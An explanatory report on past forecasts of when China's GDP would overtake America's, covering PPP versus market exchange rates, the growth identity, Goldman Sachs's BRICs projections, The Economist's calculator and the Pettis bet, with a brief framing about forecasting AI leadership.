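# Forecasts that China's GDP would overtake America's: what was predicted, how it was revised, and what it teaches about forecasting who leads in AI

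## What it means for one economy to overtake another

China has the world's second-largest economy, after the United States. The usual measure of an economy's size is gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) projected that China's GDP for the year would be $21.55 trillion and America's would be $32.64 trillion. The GDP ratio, China's GDP divided by America's, is therefore about 66%. *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (Voronoi, 2026), which ranks every country using these IMF figures, put the two countries' combined share of world output at more than 42%.

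Since 2003, banks, think tanks, international bodies and magazines have forecast when China's GDP would overtake America's. Most of these forecasts compare the two economies in current dollars at market exchange rates, and "overtake" normally refers to this comparison. The overtaking date is the first year in which a forecast puts the ratio of China's GDP to America's above 100%. Several of the predicted dates have passed, and the ratio has never reached 80%. Forecasters now make similar claims about which country will lead in artificial intelligence (AI), and the GDP forecasts are old enough to check.

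### Two ways to compare output

Each country reports its output in its own currency, so comparing economies requires a conversion rate. Callen's *Purchasing Power Parity*, an explainer for the IMF's magazine, describes the two options, the market exchange rate and purchasing power parity. They give very different figures for the size of China's economy.

Suppose China produces only haircuts, 1,000 a year at 35 yuan each. Its GDP is 35,000 yuan, or $5,000 if a dollar buys 7 yuan on the currency market. This is nominal GDP, a year's output at current prices, converted here into dollars at the market exchange rate. Suppose the United States also produces only haircuts, 1,000 a year at $20 each. Its nominal GDP is $20,000, so the ratio of China's GDP to America's is 25%, although the two countries produce the same number of haircuts.

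Purchasing power parity (PPP) is the conversion rate that corrects for this difference in prices. A haircut costs 35 yuan in one country and $20 in the other, so the PPP rate is 35 ÷ 20, or 1.75 yuan to the dollar. At that rate 35,000 yuan become $20,000, and the ratio is 100%. Actual PPP rates cover a wide range of goods and services but are applied in the same way. According to the World Bank, dividing spending in local currency by the PPP rate leaves only differences in the volume of goods and services.

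On this measure China passed the United States about a decade ago. The IMF's current data put China's GDP at 98% of America's in 2015 and 103% in 2016. The IMF had already announced the crossing in 2014, after a revision of the PPP data that year. By 2026 the ratio is 136%. CEPR, a think tank in Washington, cites World Bank figures for 2025 that give a similar ratio, with $41.2 trillion for China and $30.8 trillion for the United States.

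The choice of rate also changes China's share of world output. Callen notes that China and India have far more weight at PPP than at market rates. The IMF's April *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world output in 2026 at $126.3 trillion at market rates and $222.8 trillion at PPP. China's share rises from about a sixth at market rates to a fifth at PPP, while the American share falls from about a quarter to 15%.

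Whether PPP or nominal GDP should decide which economy is ahead is disputed. CEPR argues that PPP is generally far more useful for comparing living standards and economic power, because a car, a hospital visit or a haircut counts the same wherever it is produced, though it concedes that the adjustment for differences in quality is imperfect. The case for nominal GDP is that a country pays for imported oil, foreign companies and foreign equipment at market exchange rates, so low prices for services at home do not help it buy them. But nominal GDP can rise or fall by several percent in a year because the currency moved, even if output stays the same, and this matters a great deal for forecasting.

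A single number connects the two measures. In 2026 China's output is worth $21.55 trillion at the market exchange rate and $44.55 trillion at PPP. Dividing one by the other gives 0.48, which means that goods and services costing $100 in the United States cost on average about $48 in China. The nominal ratio is the PPP ratio multiplied by this price level:

136% × 0.48 ≈ 66%

China's nominal GDP could therefore match America's without any gain in its relative volume of output, if China's price level rose from 48% of America's to about 73%. Economists call such a rise real appreciation. It can come from a stronger yuan, higher inflation in China than in the United States, or both.

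### The identity behind every forecast

Three things move a country's GDP in dollars from one year to the next, and the haircut economy can show each of them.

- **Real growth** is growth in output after removing the effect of price changes. If China goes from 1,000 haircuts to 1,050, real growth is 5%, a factor of 1.05.
- **The GDP deflator** is the price index for everything in GDP, and its yearly change is the inflation that enters nominal GDP. If a haircut goes from 35 yuan to 35.70, inflation is 2%, a factor of 1.02.
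- **The exchange rate** turns yuan into dollars. If a dollar buys 6.8 yuan instead of 7, the yuan has risen by about 3%, a factor of 1.03.

China now produces 1,050 haircuts at 35.70 yuan each, for a GDP of 37,485 yuan, or about $5,510 at 6.8 yuan to the dollar. GDP in dollars has risen by 10%, but only half of that rise comes from extra haircuts. American GDP is already in dollars, so no exchange rate is involved. If American output grows by 2% and prices rise by 3%, GDP is multiplied by 1.02 × 1.03, or 1.051.

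Dividing the Chinese factor by the American one gives the growth of the ratio:

**yearly growth of the ratio = (China's real growth × Chinese inflation × change in the yuan) ÷ (US real growth × US inflation)**

Each term is a factor, so 5% growth is written as 1.05 and a 2% fall in prices as 0.98. The yuan term is above 1 when the yuan strengthens. In the example, the result is 1.10 ÷ 1.05, or about 1.05, so the ratio rises from 25% to 26.2%.

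This is an identity, so it holds whatever happens in either economy. Anyone who publishes a nominal overtaking date has made an assumption about all five terms, including any that the forecast does not mention. The terms carry equal weight, so a 3% fall in the yuan cancels three points of extra real growth. For example, if China's real GDP grows by 5% in a year and America's by 2.5%, while Chinese prices fall by 1%, American prices rise by 3% and the exchange rate does not change, the ratio of China's GDP to America's is multiplied by (1.05 × 0.99 × 1.00) ÷ (1.025 × 1.03), or 0.985. The ratio falls by 1.5% even though China's real growth is twice as fast.

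Much of a single year's change in the ratio of China's GDP to America's can come from sources other than real growth, as the IMF's figures for 2026 show. The IMF cut its forecast of China's real growth in 2026 to 4.5%, as The New Indian Express reported in *IMF cuts China's 2026 economic growth forecast to 4.5%* (2026). But it expects China's GDP in dollars to rise by 9.8%, from $19.63 trillion to $21.55 trillion. Chinese inflation and the yuan's exchange rate together account for a factor of about 1.05 (1.098 / 1.045), slightly more than real growth. American GDP rises by 5.8% in nominal terms, so China's GDP goes from 63.6% of America's to 66.0%. A little under half of that 3.8% increase in the ratio comes from real appreciation of the yuan.

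Because exchange rates are hard to predict, many forecasters use a simple assumption instead. The IMF's October *World Economic Outlook* (2026) holds real effective exchange rates constant at their average for 31 July to 28 August 2026. A real effective exchange rate is the value of a currency against those of the country's trading partners, adjusted for differences in inflation. The assumption leaves very little room for the yuan to rise or fall in real terms. On the IMF's figures, China's price level is 48.4% of America's in 2026 and 47.9% in 2029. The IMF's ratio of China's GDP to America's in later years is therefore mostly a forecast of relative real growth and doesn't reflect a view on whether the yuan is cheap.

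### The ratio from 2000 to 2026

The table uses the IMF's October 2026 data, in trillions of current dollars at market exchange rates. Statistical offices revise past GDP, so forecasters in 2010 or 2021 had slightly different numbers. The 2026 figures are projections because the IMF made them before the year ended.

| Year | China | United States | GDP ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1.22 | 10.25 | 12% |
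| 2005 | 2.32 | 13.04 | 18% |
| 2010 | 6.19 | 15.05 | 41% |
| 2015 | 11.28 | 18.30 | 62% |
| 2020 | 15.00 | 21.38 | 70% |
| 2021 | 18.19 | 23.75 | 77% |
| 2023 | 18.37 | 27.83 | 66% |
| 2025 | 19.63 | 30.86 | 64% |
| 2026 | 21.55 | 32.64 | 66% |

The ratio of China's nominal GDP to America's more than tripled in the ten years to 2010, peaked at roughly three-quarters in 2021, and in 2026 is back at its 2023 level. At purchasing power parity (PPP), the ratio rose from 124% to 136% between 2021 and 2026, so the fall in the nominal ratio came from prices and the exchange rate.

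### From a growth rate to a date

Once a forecaster has a figure for the yearly growth of the ratio, the overtaking date follows from compound interest. Call today's ratio R and its yearly growth factor q. After one year the ratio is R × q, after two years R × q², and after t years R × qᵗ. China draws level when this equals 1, which means that qᵗ = 1/R. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

**t = ln(1/R) ÷ ln(q)**

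With R at 0.66 in 2026, ln(1/R) is about 0.415. A gain of 3% a year makes ln(q) equal to 0.0296, so overtaking takes 0.415 ÷ 0.0296 = 14 years, until about 2040. Other rates of gain from the same starting point give the following dates.

| Yearly gain in the ratio | Years needed | Approximate overtaking date |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42 | 2068 |
| 2% | 21 | 2047 |
| 3% | 14 | 2040 |
| 4% | 11 | 2037 |

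A one-point change in China's growth advantage over America moves the overtaking date by years, and by more when the advantage is smaller. Lowering the advantage from 4% to 3% delays the date by about three years, from 3% to 2% by seven, and from 2% to 1% by twenty-one. A forecaster who expects 2% would predict 2047, but the date would be 2040 at 3% and 2068 at 1%. Overestimating the advantage therefore causes a larger error in the date than underestimating it by the same amount. If the advantage is zero, the formula gives no date, and if it is negative, the gap widens.

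One point a year is a small margin when the gain depends on five terms. A forecaster could be right about real growth in both countries and still miss by more than a point a year on Chinese inflation alone.

The overtaking date also depends on the starting ratio. With the same gain of 3% a year, a forecast from the 2021 ratio of 77% gives 2030, while one from the 2026 ratio gives 2040. A one-off change in the currency moves the date too, because it changes the ratio. At a 3% yearly gain, a lasting 10% rise in the yuan would bring the date forward by ln(1.10) ÷ ln(1.03), or a little over three years, and a lasting 10% fall would push it back by slightly more.

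Applying the formula to past growth rates illustrates how little a run of good years guarantees. Between 2000 and 2010 the ratio grew by about 13% a year. Had that pace continued, China would have overtaken America in 2018. Between 2010 and 2021 the ratio grew by 5.8% a year, which, if continued, would have put China ahead in 2026. Between 2021 and 2026 the ratio shrank by about 3% a year, so the formula gives no overtaking date.

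The IMF's projections run to 2031, when they put China's GDP at $28.55 trillion and America's at $39.96 trillion, a ratio of 71%. In these projections the ratio rises by 1.6% a year. If it kept rising at that rate, China would overtake the United States in about 2052. That date depends on the IMF's assumption about exchange rates, and an additional 1% a year of real appreciation in the yuan would bring it forward to about 2042.

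## Goldman Sachs: 2041, then 2027 and 2026, then 2035

In 2001 Jim O'Neill, an economist at the American investment bank Goldman Sachs, coined the name BRICs for Brazil, Russia, India and China, then the four largest developing economies. In *Dreaming With BRICs*, his colleagues Wilson and Purushothaman (2003) projected all four economies to 2050 and found that China's could pass America's in 2041. By 2011 the bank's economists had moved that date up to 2026, and in 2022 they pushed it back to 2035.

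| Published | Overtaking date | Forecast horizon |
|---|---|---|
| October 2003 | 2041 | 38 years |
| December 2005 | 2040 | 35 years |
| March 2007 | 2027 | 20 years |
| December 2009 | 2027 | 18 years |
| December 2011 | 2026 | 15 years |
| December 2022 | around 2035 | 13 years |

Goldman's economists kept the same basic model throughout, which makes it possible to see which assumptions moved the date.

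### The model of 2003

Wilson and Purushothaman built each country's GDP from workers, capital (machines, buildings and infrastructure) and total factor productivity (TFP), which is the output a country gets from a given amount of both. They combined the three in a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard textbook formula under which growth rates roughly add up:

**output growth ≈ TFP growth + ⅓ × capital growth + ⅔ × labour growth**

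The one-third is a common estimate of the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital.

They estimated future labour from the US Census Bureau's projections of the population aged 15 to 60, assuming that a stable share of it would work. They estimated future capital by starting from the existing stock, subtracting 4% a year for depreciation and adding each year's investment, which they set for China at 36% of GDP, falling to 30% by 2015. If the stock is worth 2.8 years of output, investment of 36% of GDP adds about 13% to it, so it grows by about 9% after depreciation.

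Productivity grows through catch-up with the United States:

**TFP growth = 1.3% − 1.5% × ln(income per head ÷ US income per head)**

The 1.3% is the assumed long-run TFP growth rate for the United States, and the 1.5% is the convergence speed. The logarithm is negative for any poorer country, so the second term adds to growth, but by less as the income gap closes. The formula gives a country with an eighth of American income per head TFP growth of 1.3% + 1.5% × 2.08, or 4.4% a year, and one with half of American income per head 2.3%.

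The last equation turns the result into dollars:

**real appreciation = growth of output per worker − 2%**

The 2% is long-run US productivity growth. The reasoning is that richer countries tend to have exchange rates closer to PPP. As factories become more productive, wages rise across the economy, including for barbers, and the price of a haircut moves towards the price in rich countries.

Suppose the country with an eighth of American income has a labour force growing by 1% a year and capital growing by 9%. Its output grows by 4.4% + 3.0% + 0.7%, or 8.1%. Output per worker grows by about 7.1%, so the currency gains 5.1% in real terms, and GDP in constant dollars rises by almost 14%. Wilson and Purushothaman projected similar figures for China in 2005, with real growth of 7.9% and a 12.8% rise in dollar GDP.

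Faster catch-up therefore raises China's dollar GDP in two ways, through higher output and a stronger currency. When Goldman Sachs cut China's convergence speed by a third in a sensitivity test, average growth over 50 years fell only from 4.8% to 4.3%, but dollar GDP in 2050 fell by 39%. Losing half a point of growth every year for 50 years lowers output by about 21%, and an equal loss in the currency's value brings the total to 38%. Investment mattered much less. Lowering China's investment rate by five points of GDP reduced average growth to 2030 from 5.7% to 5.5%.

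Wilson and Purushothaman attributed about two-thirds of the increase in the four countries' dollar GDP to real growth and one-third to rising currencies. They projected that the yuan would appreciate by 289% in real terms by 2050, nearly quadrupling in value. The one-third share understates how much the overtaking date depended on appreciation, because growth and appreciation multiply. With the same real growth and no appreciation, China's GDP would have reached only about a third of America's by 2050.

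### What the authors claimed for it

The 2003 paper gives 2041 in its chart of overtaking dates and its note on China, but 2039 in one bullet point. The year-by-year table supports 2041, with China at 94% of American GDP in 2039 and just ahead in 2041, at $28.0 trillion against $27.9 trillion in 2003 dollars. The bullet point probably confuses China overtaking America with the four BRICs together overtaking the G6 (the United States, Japan, Germany, France, Italy and Britain), which happens in 2039 in the forecast.

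Wilson and Purushothaman called their projections optimistic because they assumed reasonably successful development, and saw "a good chance" of missing them through bad policy or bad luck. They recalled that earlier predictions of the Soviet Union or Japan overtaking the United States had gone badly wrong. They warned that simple extrapolation "gives silly answers over long timeframes". If China kept growing at 8% a year, they calculated, its economy would be three times the size of America's by 2030 and 25 times by 2050. Two years later, in *How Solid are the BRICs?*, O'Neill, Wilson and colleagues (2005) complained that readers had taken 2041 as a forecast, when it was the date by which China could overtake America "if everything went right".

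Wilson and Purushothaman had some evidence that their method worked. They had applied it to 11 countries as of 1960 and compared the projected growth with what happened over the next 40 years. This was easier than a real forecast, because they used the actual population figures for those years, which nobody had in 1960. The projections came close for the rich countries. They were too high for India, Brazil and Argentina, and too low, sometimes by a lot, for the fast-growing Asian economies. For a decade and a half after their forecast, China also grew faster than they had projected.

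### How 2041 became 2027

By December 2005 each of the BRICs had beaten its projected growth for 2004 by at least a percentage point. In their first revision, O'Neill and colleagues updated the data and population projections and moved the date from 2041 to 2040.

The large change came in March 2007, when Wilson and Stupnytska (2007), in *The N-11*, put the date at 2027, compared with 2035 in their previous projections. The bank had evidently already changed the date since December 2005. They listed stronger recent performance and "somewhat more optimistic assumptions about productivity growth" among the main reasons the BRICs were catching up faster.

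Most of the fourteen-year change in China's overtaking date came from new assumptions about the future. In 2006 China's GDP was 20% of America's, on the figures then available. The 2003 projection had 16% for that year and reached 20% between 2008 and 2009. China was therefore less than three years ahead of the projection, and the new assumptions accounted for the other eleven years or so.

The main one was the convergence speed. Wilson and Stupnytska linked it to the Growth Environment Score, an index Goldman had built from 13 indicators such as inflation, schooling and corruption. China's score implied a speed of 1.0%, lower than the 1.5% used in 2003. They instead used 2.0% until 2020, tapering to 1.5% by 2035. They argued that countries with a planned-economy past had huge inefficiencies to remove and could catch up faster, and added that without this assumption the model could not match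 China's growth at the time.

The convergence speed in the 2007 projection was set to fit a boom and kept there for 13 more years. For a country with an eighth of American income per person, raising the speed from 1.5% to 2.0% adds about a point a year to TFP growth, and the currency equation adds at least another point to growth in dollars. As a result, the ratio of China's GDP to America's rises by about 9% a year between 2006 and 2020 in the 2007 projection, compared with 7% in the 2003 one. After 2020 the two papers have almost the same real growth for China.

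Goldman's China economists thought that even this path might be too low. After the 2008 financial crisis, O'Neill and Stupnytska (2009), in *The Long-Term Outlook for the BRICs and N-11 Post Crisis*, repeated the 2027 forecast and judged the long-term projections "more, rather than less, likely to be realised", because the BRICs were coming out of the crisis in better shape than the rich countries. In May 2010 Wilson, Kelston and Ahmed (2010), in *Is this the 'BRICs Decade'?*, expected the four BRICs' combined GDP to overtake that of the United States by 2018.

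### 2026, and the retreat to 2035

In December 2011 Goldman published its earliest date for China's GDP to pass America's. Dominic Wilson, Kamakshya Trivedi, Stacy Carlson and José Ursúa expected this to happen in 2026, and expected the four BRIC economies together to pass the United States in 2015, according to a passage reproduced in The Moscow Times' *BRICs Halfway There* (2012). The 2015 date was three years earlier than the one Goldman had given nineteen months before, and it was wrong. In Goldman's later figures for 2020, the four economies' combined GDP was $21.3 trillion, still slightly below America's $21.8 trillion (both in 2021 dollars).

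In 2011, Goldman's economists did expect growth in the BRICs to slow, perhaps to about 4% by 2050 as working-age populations shrank, according to the trade magazine Financial Advisor. But the mood had changed since 2003. A column in the Indian newspaper Business Standard (2011) recalled that the 2003 projections had once seemed far-out and compared them to the cautious forecasts of someone who hedges his bets. In these years, The Economist, Standard Chartered and IHS published even earlier dates for China to overtake America.

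In *The Path to 2075*, Daly and Gedminas (2022) checked the 2011 projections against the outcomes and issued new ones. The table compares the two papers' figures for average annual real growth. In the 2022 columns, the figures for 2010–19 are actual growth.

| Period | China, 2011 paper | China, 2022 paper | US, 2011 paper | US, 2022 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–19 | 7.5% | 7.7% | 2.2% | 2.3% |
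| 2020–29 | 5.4% | 4.2% | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 2030–39 | 3.5% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 1.7% |

The growth forecasts for both countries were almost exactly right for 2010–19. Across all countries, growth fell short of the forecasts by an average of 0.6 percentage points a year, with the largest shortfalls in Russia and Latin America. The error that mattered for the overtaking date was in the exchange rate. Daly and Gedminas found that their currency model had worked reasonably well over the decade with one "very prominent exception", the dollar, which had risen sharply when the model implied that it should fall.

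The 2026 date in the 2011 paper depended partly on a weaker dollar. China's GDP was 41% of America's in 2010, and the paper's growth rates would have raised that to about 80% by 2026. To reach 100%, the yuan also had to gain between a fifth and a quarter in real terms. Someone who checked only the growth forecasts in 2019 would have thought China was on track to overtake America in 2026.

Daly and Gedminas put the new date at around 2035 and attributed the delay mainly to lower potential growth in China, most of it the result of demography. They also changed the model to allow for people retiring later as populations age, which reduces the effect of a shrinking working-age population, and lowered the general rate of catch-up to fit the past 40 years. They dropped the Growth Environment Score from the convergence calculation because it had explained past growth well but predicted future growth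 poorly. They replaced it with momentum, which gives a country that has converged quickly over the past decade extra productivity growth that fades with a half-life of five years. China and India had the most momentum of the large economies. The new model still projected China's recent success forward, as Wilson and Stupnytska had in 2007, but did so more carefully by making the effect fade.

Goldman's economists expected some readers to be surprised that China would overtake the United States at all, and gave three reasons why it would. China's GDP had already risen from 12% of America's in 2000 to a little under 80%. They put China's potential growth for 2024–29 at 4.0%, against 1.9% for the United States. They also expected some of the dollar's overvaluation against the yuan to unwind over the next 10 to 15 years.

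The last reason matters more than its place in the list suggests. Goldman's figures put China's GDP at 91% of America's in 2030, and its projected growth rates alone would raise that to about 98% by 2040. It projects that China will grow by 1.6% a year in the 2040s and the United States by 1.5%, and that America will grow faster than China after that. Without a stronger yuan, China's GDP would therefore come very close to America's but probably not overtake it.

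### The 2003 path against the outcome

Readers can check the forecast long before 2041 because the 2003 paper includes a year-by-year table. The table's figures are in 2003 dollars, while the IMF's ratios use current dollars, so the report needs to explain why the two are comparable.

Wilson and Purushothaman calculated China's GDP as real output multiplied by a real exchange rate, which already covers Chinese inflation and changes in the yuan. Only American inflation is missing, and it is missing from both countries' figures. If American prices double, both GDPs in current dollars are twice the constant-dollar figures and the ratio stays the same. (They assumed that any extra inflation in China would weaken the yuan by an equal amount, which leaves dollar GDP unchanged.)

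| Year | 2003 projection | 2007 projection | Outcome (IMF, October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 23% | 32% | 41% |
| 2015 | 32% | 50% | 62% |
| 2020 | 43% | 70% | 70% |
| 2025 | 56% | 92% | 64% |

At first, China was far ahead of the 2003 projection. Wilson and Purushothaman expected it to become the world's second-largest economy in 2016, and it did so in 2010. By 2015 the ratio of China's GDP to America's was 30 percentage points above their projection. The gap has since narrowed to 8 percentage points, because the projected ratio kept rising while the actual ratio peaked in 2021 and then fell. The 2003 projection is 69% for 2030 and 71% for 2031, and the IMF now also projects 71% for 2031.

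Part of the remaining gap comes from revisions of past data. In 2003 the published GDP figures for 2000 were $1,078 billion for China and $9,825 billion for America, a ratio of 11.0%. The IMF's current figures are $1,220 billion and $10,250 billion, or 11.9%. If the 2003 projection had started from today's figures and grown at the same rate, it would have reached 47% in 2020 and 63% in 2026, compared with outcomes of 70% and 66%. This correction is rough, because statisticians may have revised later years by more than they revised 2000. If the revisions have raised the ratio by 13% or more, China is now behind the 2003 path.

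The first forecast, from 2003, gave a better overtaking date than the revisions that followed during the boom. The 2026 date has failed, with China's GDP at 66% of America's, and 2027 would require that ratio to rise by half in a single year. The 2041 date is still possible, although the ratio would have to grow by 2.8% a year and the IMF projects 1.6%. It is less clear which projection had the better path. The 2007 projection was closer than the 2003 one in 2010 and 2015 and exactly right in 2020, and its average miss over the four years in the table is 12 points, against 21 for the 2003 projection. It went wrong only when the ratio stopped rising, but by 2025 it was 28 points too high.

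The 2003 projection is also close today because two large errors have nearly cancelled out, so it deserves less credit than the ratios alone suggest. It projected that China would grow by 7.2% a year in 2005–10, 5.9% in 2010–15 and 5.0% in 2015–20, but Daly and Gedminas put actual growth at 10.3% a year in the 2000s and 7.7% in the 2010s. It also projected that the yuan would gain about 16% in real terms between 2021 and 2026, whereas on the IMF's figures China's price level fell by about 22% relative to America's.

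### The dollar since 2022

Daly and Gedminas described the 2010s as a decade of American exceptionalism that was unlikely to be repeated. The United States had slightly beaten its growth projection, the only large rich country to do so, and the dollar had risen well above the value implied by PPP. They expected both advantages to fade. The dollar's strength had thrown off the date forecast in 2011, and their expectation that it would reverse now supported the new date.

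The yuan has since moved in the opposite direction. China's price level fell from 62% of America's in 2021 to 48% in 2026. Over the same period the PPP ratio, which mainly tracks relative real growth, rose by 1.9% a year, close to the 2.1-point growth advantage that Daly and Gedminas projected for 2024–29. As in the 2010s, they have been roughly right about relative growth but wrong about the currency.

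Four years is a short test, and they said they expected at least a partial reversal only over horizons of more than five years. The IMF's figures for 2026 include a real appreciation of a little under 2% in the yuan, which may be the start of it. But the 2022 projection implies a ratio a little above 80% in 2026, which is already at least 15 points too high, while the 2003 projection is 8 points too low after 23 years.

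The ratio of China's GDP to America's would now have to grow by 4.7% a year to reach 100% in 2035. If the yuan recovered everything it has lost in real terms since 2021, the ratio would rise from 66% to about 84%. Adding the growth rates that Daly and Gedminas projected for the two countries would bring it to roughly 94% in 2035. For China to catch up by their date, the yuan would have to rise well above its 2021 level in real terms, or China would have to outgrow America by more than they expected.

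## The Economist, Standard Chartered and IHS: forecasts whose dates have passed

Between 2010 and 2014, The Economist, the bank Standard Chartered and the research firm IHS published a total of six dates for China's GDP to overtake America's. All six fell between 2018 and 2024, earlier than Goldman's 2026. The last column of the table gives the ratio of China's GDP to America's in each forecast year, according to current data.

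| Forecaster | Published | Overtaking date | Forecast horizon | GDP ratio in that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Chartered | November 2010 | 2020 | 10 years | 70% |
| The Economist | December 2010 | 2019 | 9 years | 68% |
| The Economist | December 2011 | 2018 | 7 years | 68% |
| Standard Chartered | November 2013 | 2022 | 9 years | 70% |
| The Economist | August 2014 | 2021 | 7 years | 77% |
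| IHS | September 2014 | 2024 | 10 years | 65% |

The Economist published a figure for every term in the calculation, so its forecast is the easiest to check.

### The Economist's calculator

In December 2010 The Economist put an interactive chart on its website and let readers enter their own figures for real growth and inflation in the two countries and for the yuan's exchange rate. The page that introduced it, *We invite you to predict when China will overtake America*, also gave the magazine's "best guess" for the next ten years:

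- real growth of 7.75% a year in China and 2.5% in America
- inflation, measured by the GDP deflator, of 4% in China and 1.5% in America
- a yuan that rises by 3% a year against the dollar

Put into the identity for the growth of the ratio, these figures give

(1.0775 × 1.04 × 1.03) ÷ (1.025 × 1.015) = 1.154 ÷ 1.040 ≈ 1.109

The ratio therefore grows by about 11% a year. The Georgian news agency GHN, in its report on the forecast, put China's 2010 GDP at $5.9 trillion and America's at $14.5 trillion, a ratio of 41%. After eight years of 11% growth the ratio is 94%, and after nine it is 104%, so China overtakes America in 2019.

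According to a passage that Wasito (2011) quotes in *The world's biggest economy*, China would overtake America in 2022 if both countries kept growing at the pace of the previous ten years (10.5% in China and 1.7% in America) and nothing else changed. The Economist called this kind of extrapolation "crude" and recalled the forecasts of the mid-1980s that Japan would become the largest economy. It expected China to slow as the working-age population began to shrink and productivity growth declined, so it assumed Chinese growth of 7.75% instead of 10.5%.

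The Economist's own date was still three years earlier than the crude one, because it added inflation and the exchange rate. Chinese inflation had averaged 3.8% over the previous decade, against 2.2% in America, and the yuan had risen by 4.2% a year since 2005, when China ended its fixed rate against the dollar. Together these amount to a real appreciation of about 5.8% a year. The magazine's assumptions for the next decade imply 5.5%. It had cut its assumed growth rate for China by more than a quarter but left the assumed rise in China's relative price level almost unchanged.

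The magazine assumed real appreciation for the reason Goldman's economists gave, that a poor country's real exchange rate should rise as its productivity catches up. This assumption affected the date slightly more than growth did. Of the 11% yearly gain in the ratio, about 5.5 points came from real appreciation and 5.1 from China's faster real growth. With the same growth rates and no real appreciation, the forecast date would have been 2028.

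Readers could have found this out by changing the inflation and currency figures themselves. The only sensitivity test on the page lowered China's real growth to 5% and left the other assumptions alone, which moved the date from 2019 to 2022. The page did not mention that a yuan that stayed flat against the dollar would have delayed the date by slightly more, about three and a half years. Anyone who read only the published test would have concluded that the forecast was robust, since even a severe slowdown delayed the date by just three years.

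### From 2019 to 2018 to 2021

A year later the magazine brought the date forward to 2018. Its article, *The year when the Chinese economy will truly eclipse America's* (2012), kept all five assumptions and attributed the change to the latest data, which showed that China's GDP in dollars had risen by more than expected in 2011. The calculator page also had new figures. With Chinese growth of 5%, the version that the Spanish group Economistas Frente a la Crisis reposted under the same title now gave 2021 instead of 2022.

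The date moved because 2011 was an exceptional year. On current figures, China's GDP in dollars rose by 24%, compared with the 15% a year the magazine had assumed. Real growth was 9.5%, inflation was about 8% and the yuan gained almost 5%, all above the magazine's assumptions. Inflation has not come near 8% since, and from 2012 to 2019 it averaged 2%, half the rate assumed in the calculator.

In August 2014 The Economist reviewed its assumptions and postponed the date to 2021. It found that real growth had been close to its forecast and that the surprises had been the currency and falling inflation. That explanation was right, but the new date still required the ratio of China's GDP to America's to rise by more than 7% a year from 61% in 2014. The ratio rose by 3.4% a year, to 77% in 2021.

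### Each assumption against the outcome

Official data now cover 2010 to 2019. China's real GDP grew by an average of 7.3% a year, calculated from growth of 9.5% in 2011 and the IMF series in *Real Gross Domestic Product (GDP) for China, People's Republic of*, published by FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Nominal GDP in yuan grew by 10.2% a year, so the GDP deflator rose by 2.7% a year. The dollar averaged 6.77 yuan in 2010 and 6.91 in 2019, according to FRED's *Chinese Yuan Renminbi to U.S. Dollar Spot Exchange Rate*, so the yuan fell by 2% over nine years, or 0.2% a year. American real growth was about 2.4% a year and inflation about 1.7%.

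The table replaces one assumption at a time with its actual outcome and keeps The Economist's other four. With all five original assumptions, China's GDP would overtake America's in 8.6 years, starting from 41% of it.

| Assumption replaced | Assumed | Outcome, 2010–19 | Years to overtake | Change in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's real growth | 7.75% | 7.3% | 8.9 | +0.3 |
| Chinese inflation | 4% | 2.7% | 9.8 | +1.2 |
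| Change in the yuan | +3% | −0.2% | 12.4 | +3.8 |
| US real growth | 2.5% | 2.4% | 8.5 | −0.1 |
| US inflation | 1.5% | 1.7% | 8.7 | +0.1 |
| All five | | | 16.2 | +7.6 |

The forecast for China's growth was off by less than half a percentage point a year, which is very good for a decade that included a euro crisis and a trade war. That error accounts for about four months of the delay. The American errors nearly cancelled each other out. Correcting Chinese inflation and the yuan together, without changing any growth figures, accounts for about six and a half of the seven and a half years.

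The individual delays add up to only 5.4 years because the errors compound. Losing a percentage point delays the crossover by less than a year when the rate is 11%, but by about three years when it is 6%.

The ratio of China's GDP to America's rose by 5.7% a year in the 2010s. At that pace, China would have overtaken America in 2027. To get 2027 from the calculator by changing only China's real growth, a reader would have had to enter 2.6% a year. Hardly anyone in 2010 would have thought that plausible, and actual growth was almost three times as high.

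The currency assumption looked sound for the first three years. By 2013 a dollar bought 6.15 yuan, so the yuan had gained 10%, slightly more than 3% a year would give. It then lost 11% by 2019. If it had kept rising by 3% a year, a dollar would have bought about 5.2 yuan in 2019.

According to GHN's report, the forecast also had China passing America by 2016 at PPP, which the yuan's market rate hardly affects. China did pass America that year.

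### The bet with Michael Pettis

Michael Pettis, a finance professor at Peking University's Guanghua School of Management, thought 2018 far too early and in 2012 offered to bet against it. The magazine's Free Exchange blog accepted and added a wager on Pettis's own forecast, which was that China's growth would collapse. Pettis, in *The Economist sees (and raises)*, set out the terms:

- The Economist said that China would be the world's largest economy in 2018 at the exchange rate of the time. Pettis disagreed.
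- Pettis said that China's real growth would average 3.5% or less for the rest of the decade. The Economist disagreed.

Pettis had hoped that the magazine would help promote young musicians from Beijing if he won. It couldn't commit to the logistics, so it instead proposed whisky or baijiu, a Chinese spirit, and he accepted.

Pettis based his forecast on household consumption, which made up only about a third of spending in China, while investment made up about half, according to the BBC's *Economist magazine bets professor over China's future*. He argued that the country had run out of investments worth making. An unused airport adds as much to GDP in the year it is built as a busy one, but it never earns enough to repay the debt. Investment would eventually have to stop growing, and the economy would have to rely on consumption.

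A simplified calculation shows why Pettis ended up near 3%. Suppose consumption is a third of GDP and grows by 7.5% a year, the middle of Pettis's 7–8% range, while everything else stays flat. GDP then grows by 2.5% in the first year and by an average of 2.9% a year over eight years, as consumption's share rises. For GDP to grow by 7.5% in the first year, consumption would have to grow by more than 22%. Pettis thought China could avoid such slow growth only if the state transferred a large amount of wealth to households, for example by privatising state companies. But he thought politically connected interests would block this.

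Pettis also wrote that even people who doubted the investment booms in Brazil and Japan had seriously underestimated how hard the aftermath would be. His example was the economist Paul Krugman, who warned against the hype about Japan in 1994 but still wrote only that Japan would "probably" not overtake the United States by 2047. Pettis called himself an outlier "with some trepidation". He recalled that local academic economists expected growth of 8–9% when he first made the forecast and 5–7% by the time of the bet.

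Simon Cox, the magazine's Asia economics editor, agreed with much of this. He told the BBC that China's investment rate was too high and much of the investment inefficient. But China still had very little capital per worker by Japanese or Western standards, so it was far from running out of useful things to build. He also thought long-run growth depends less on who does the spending than on skills and technology, which China was good at absorbing from abroad. If consumers did not spend enough, the government could fill the gap, even with projects of modest value.

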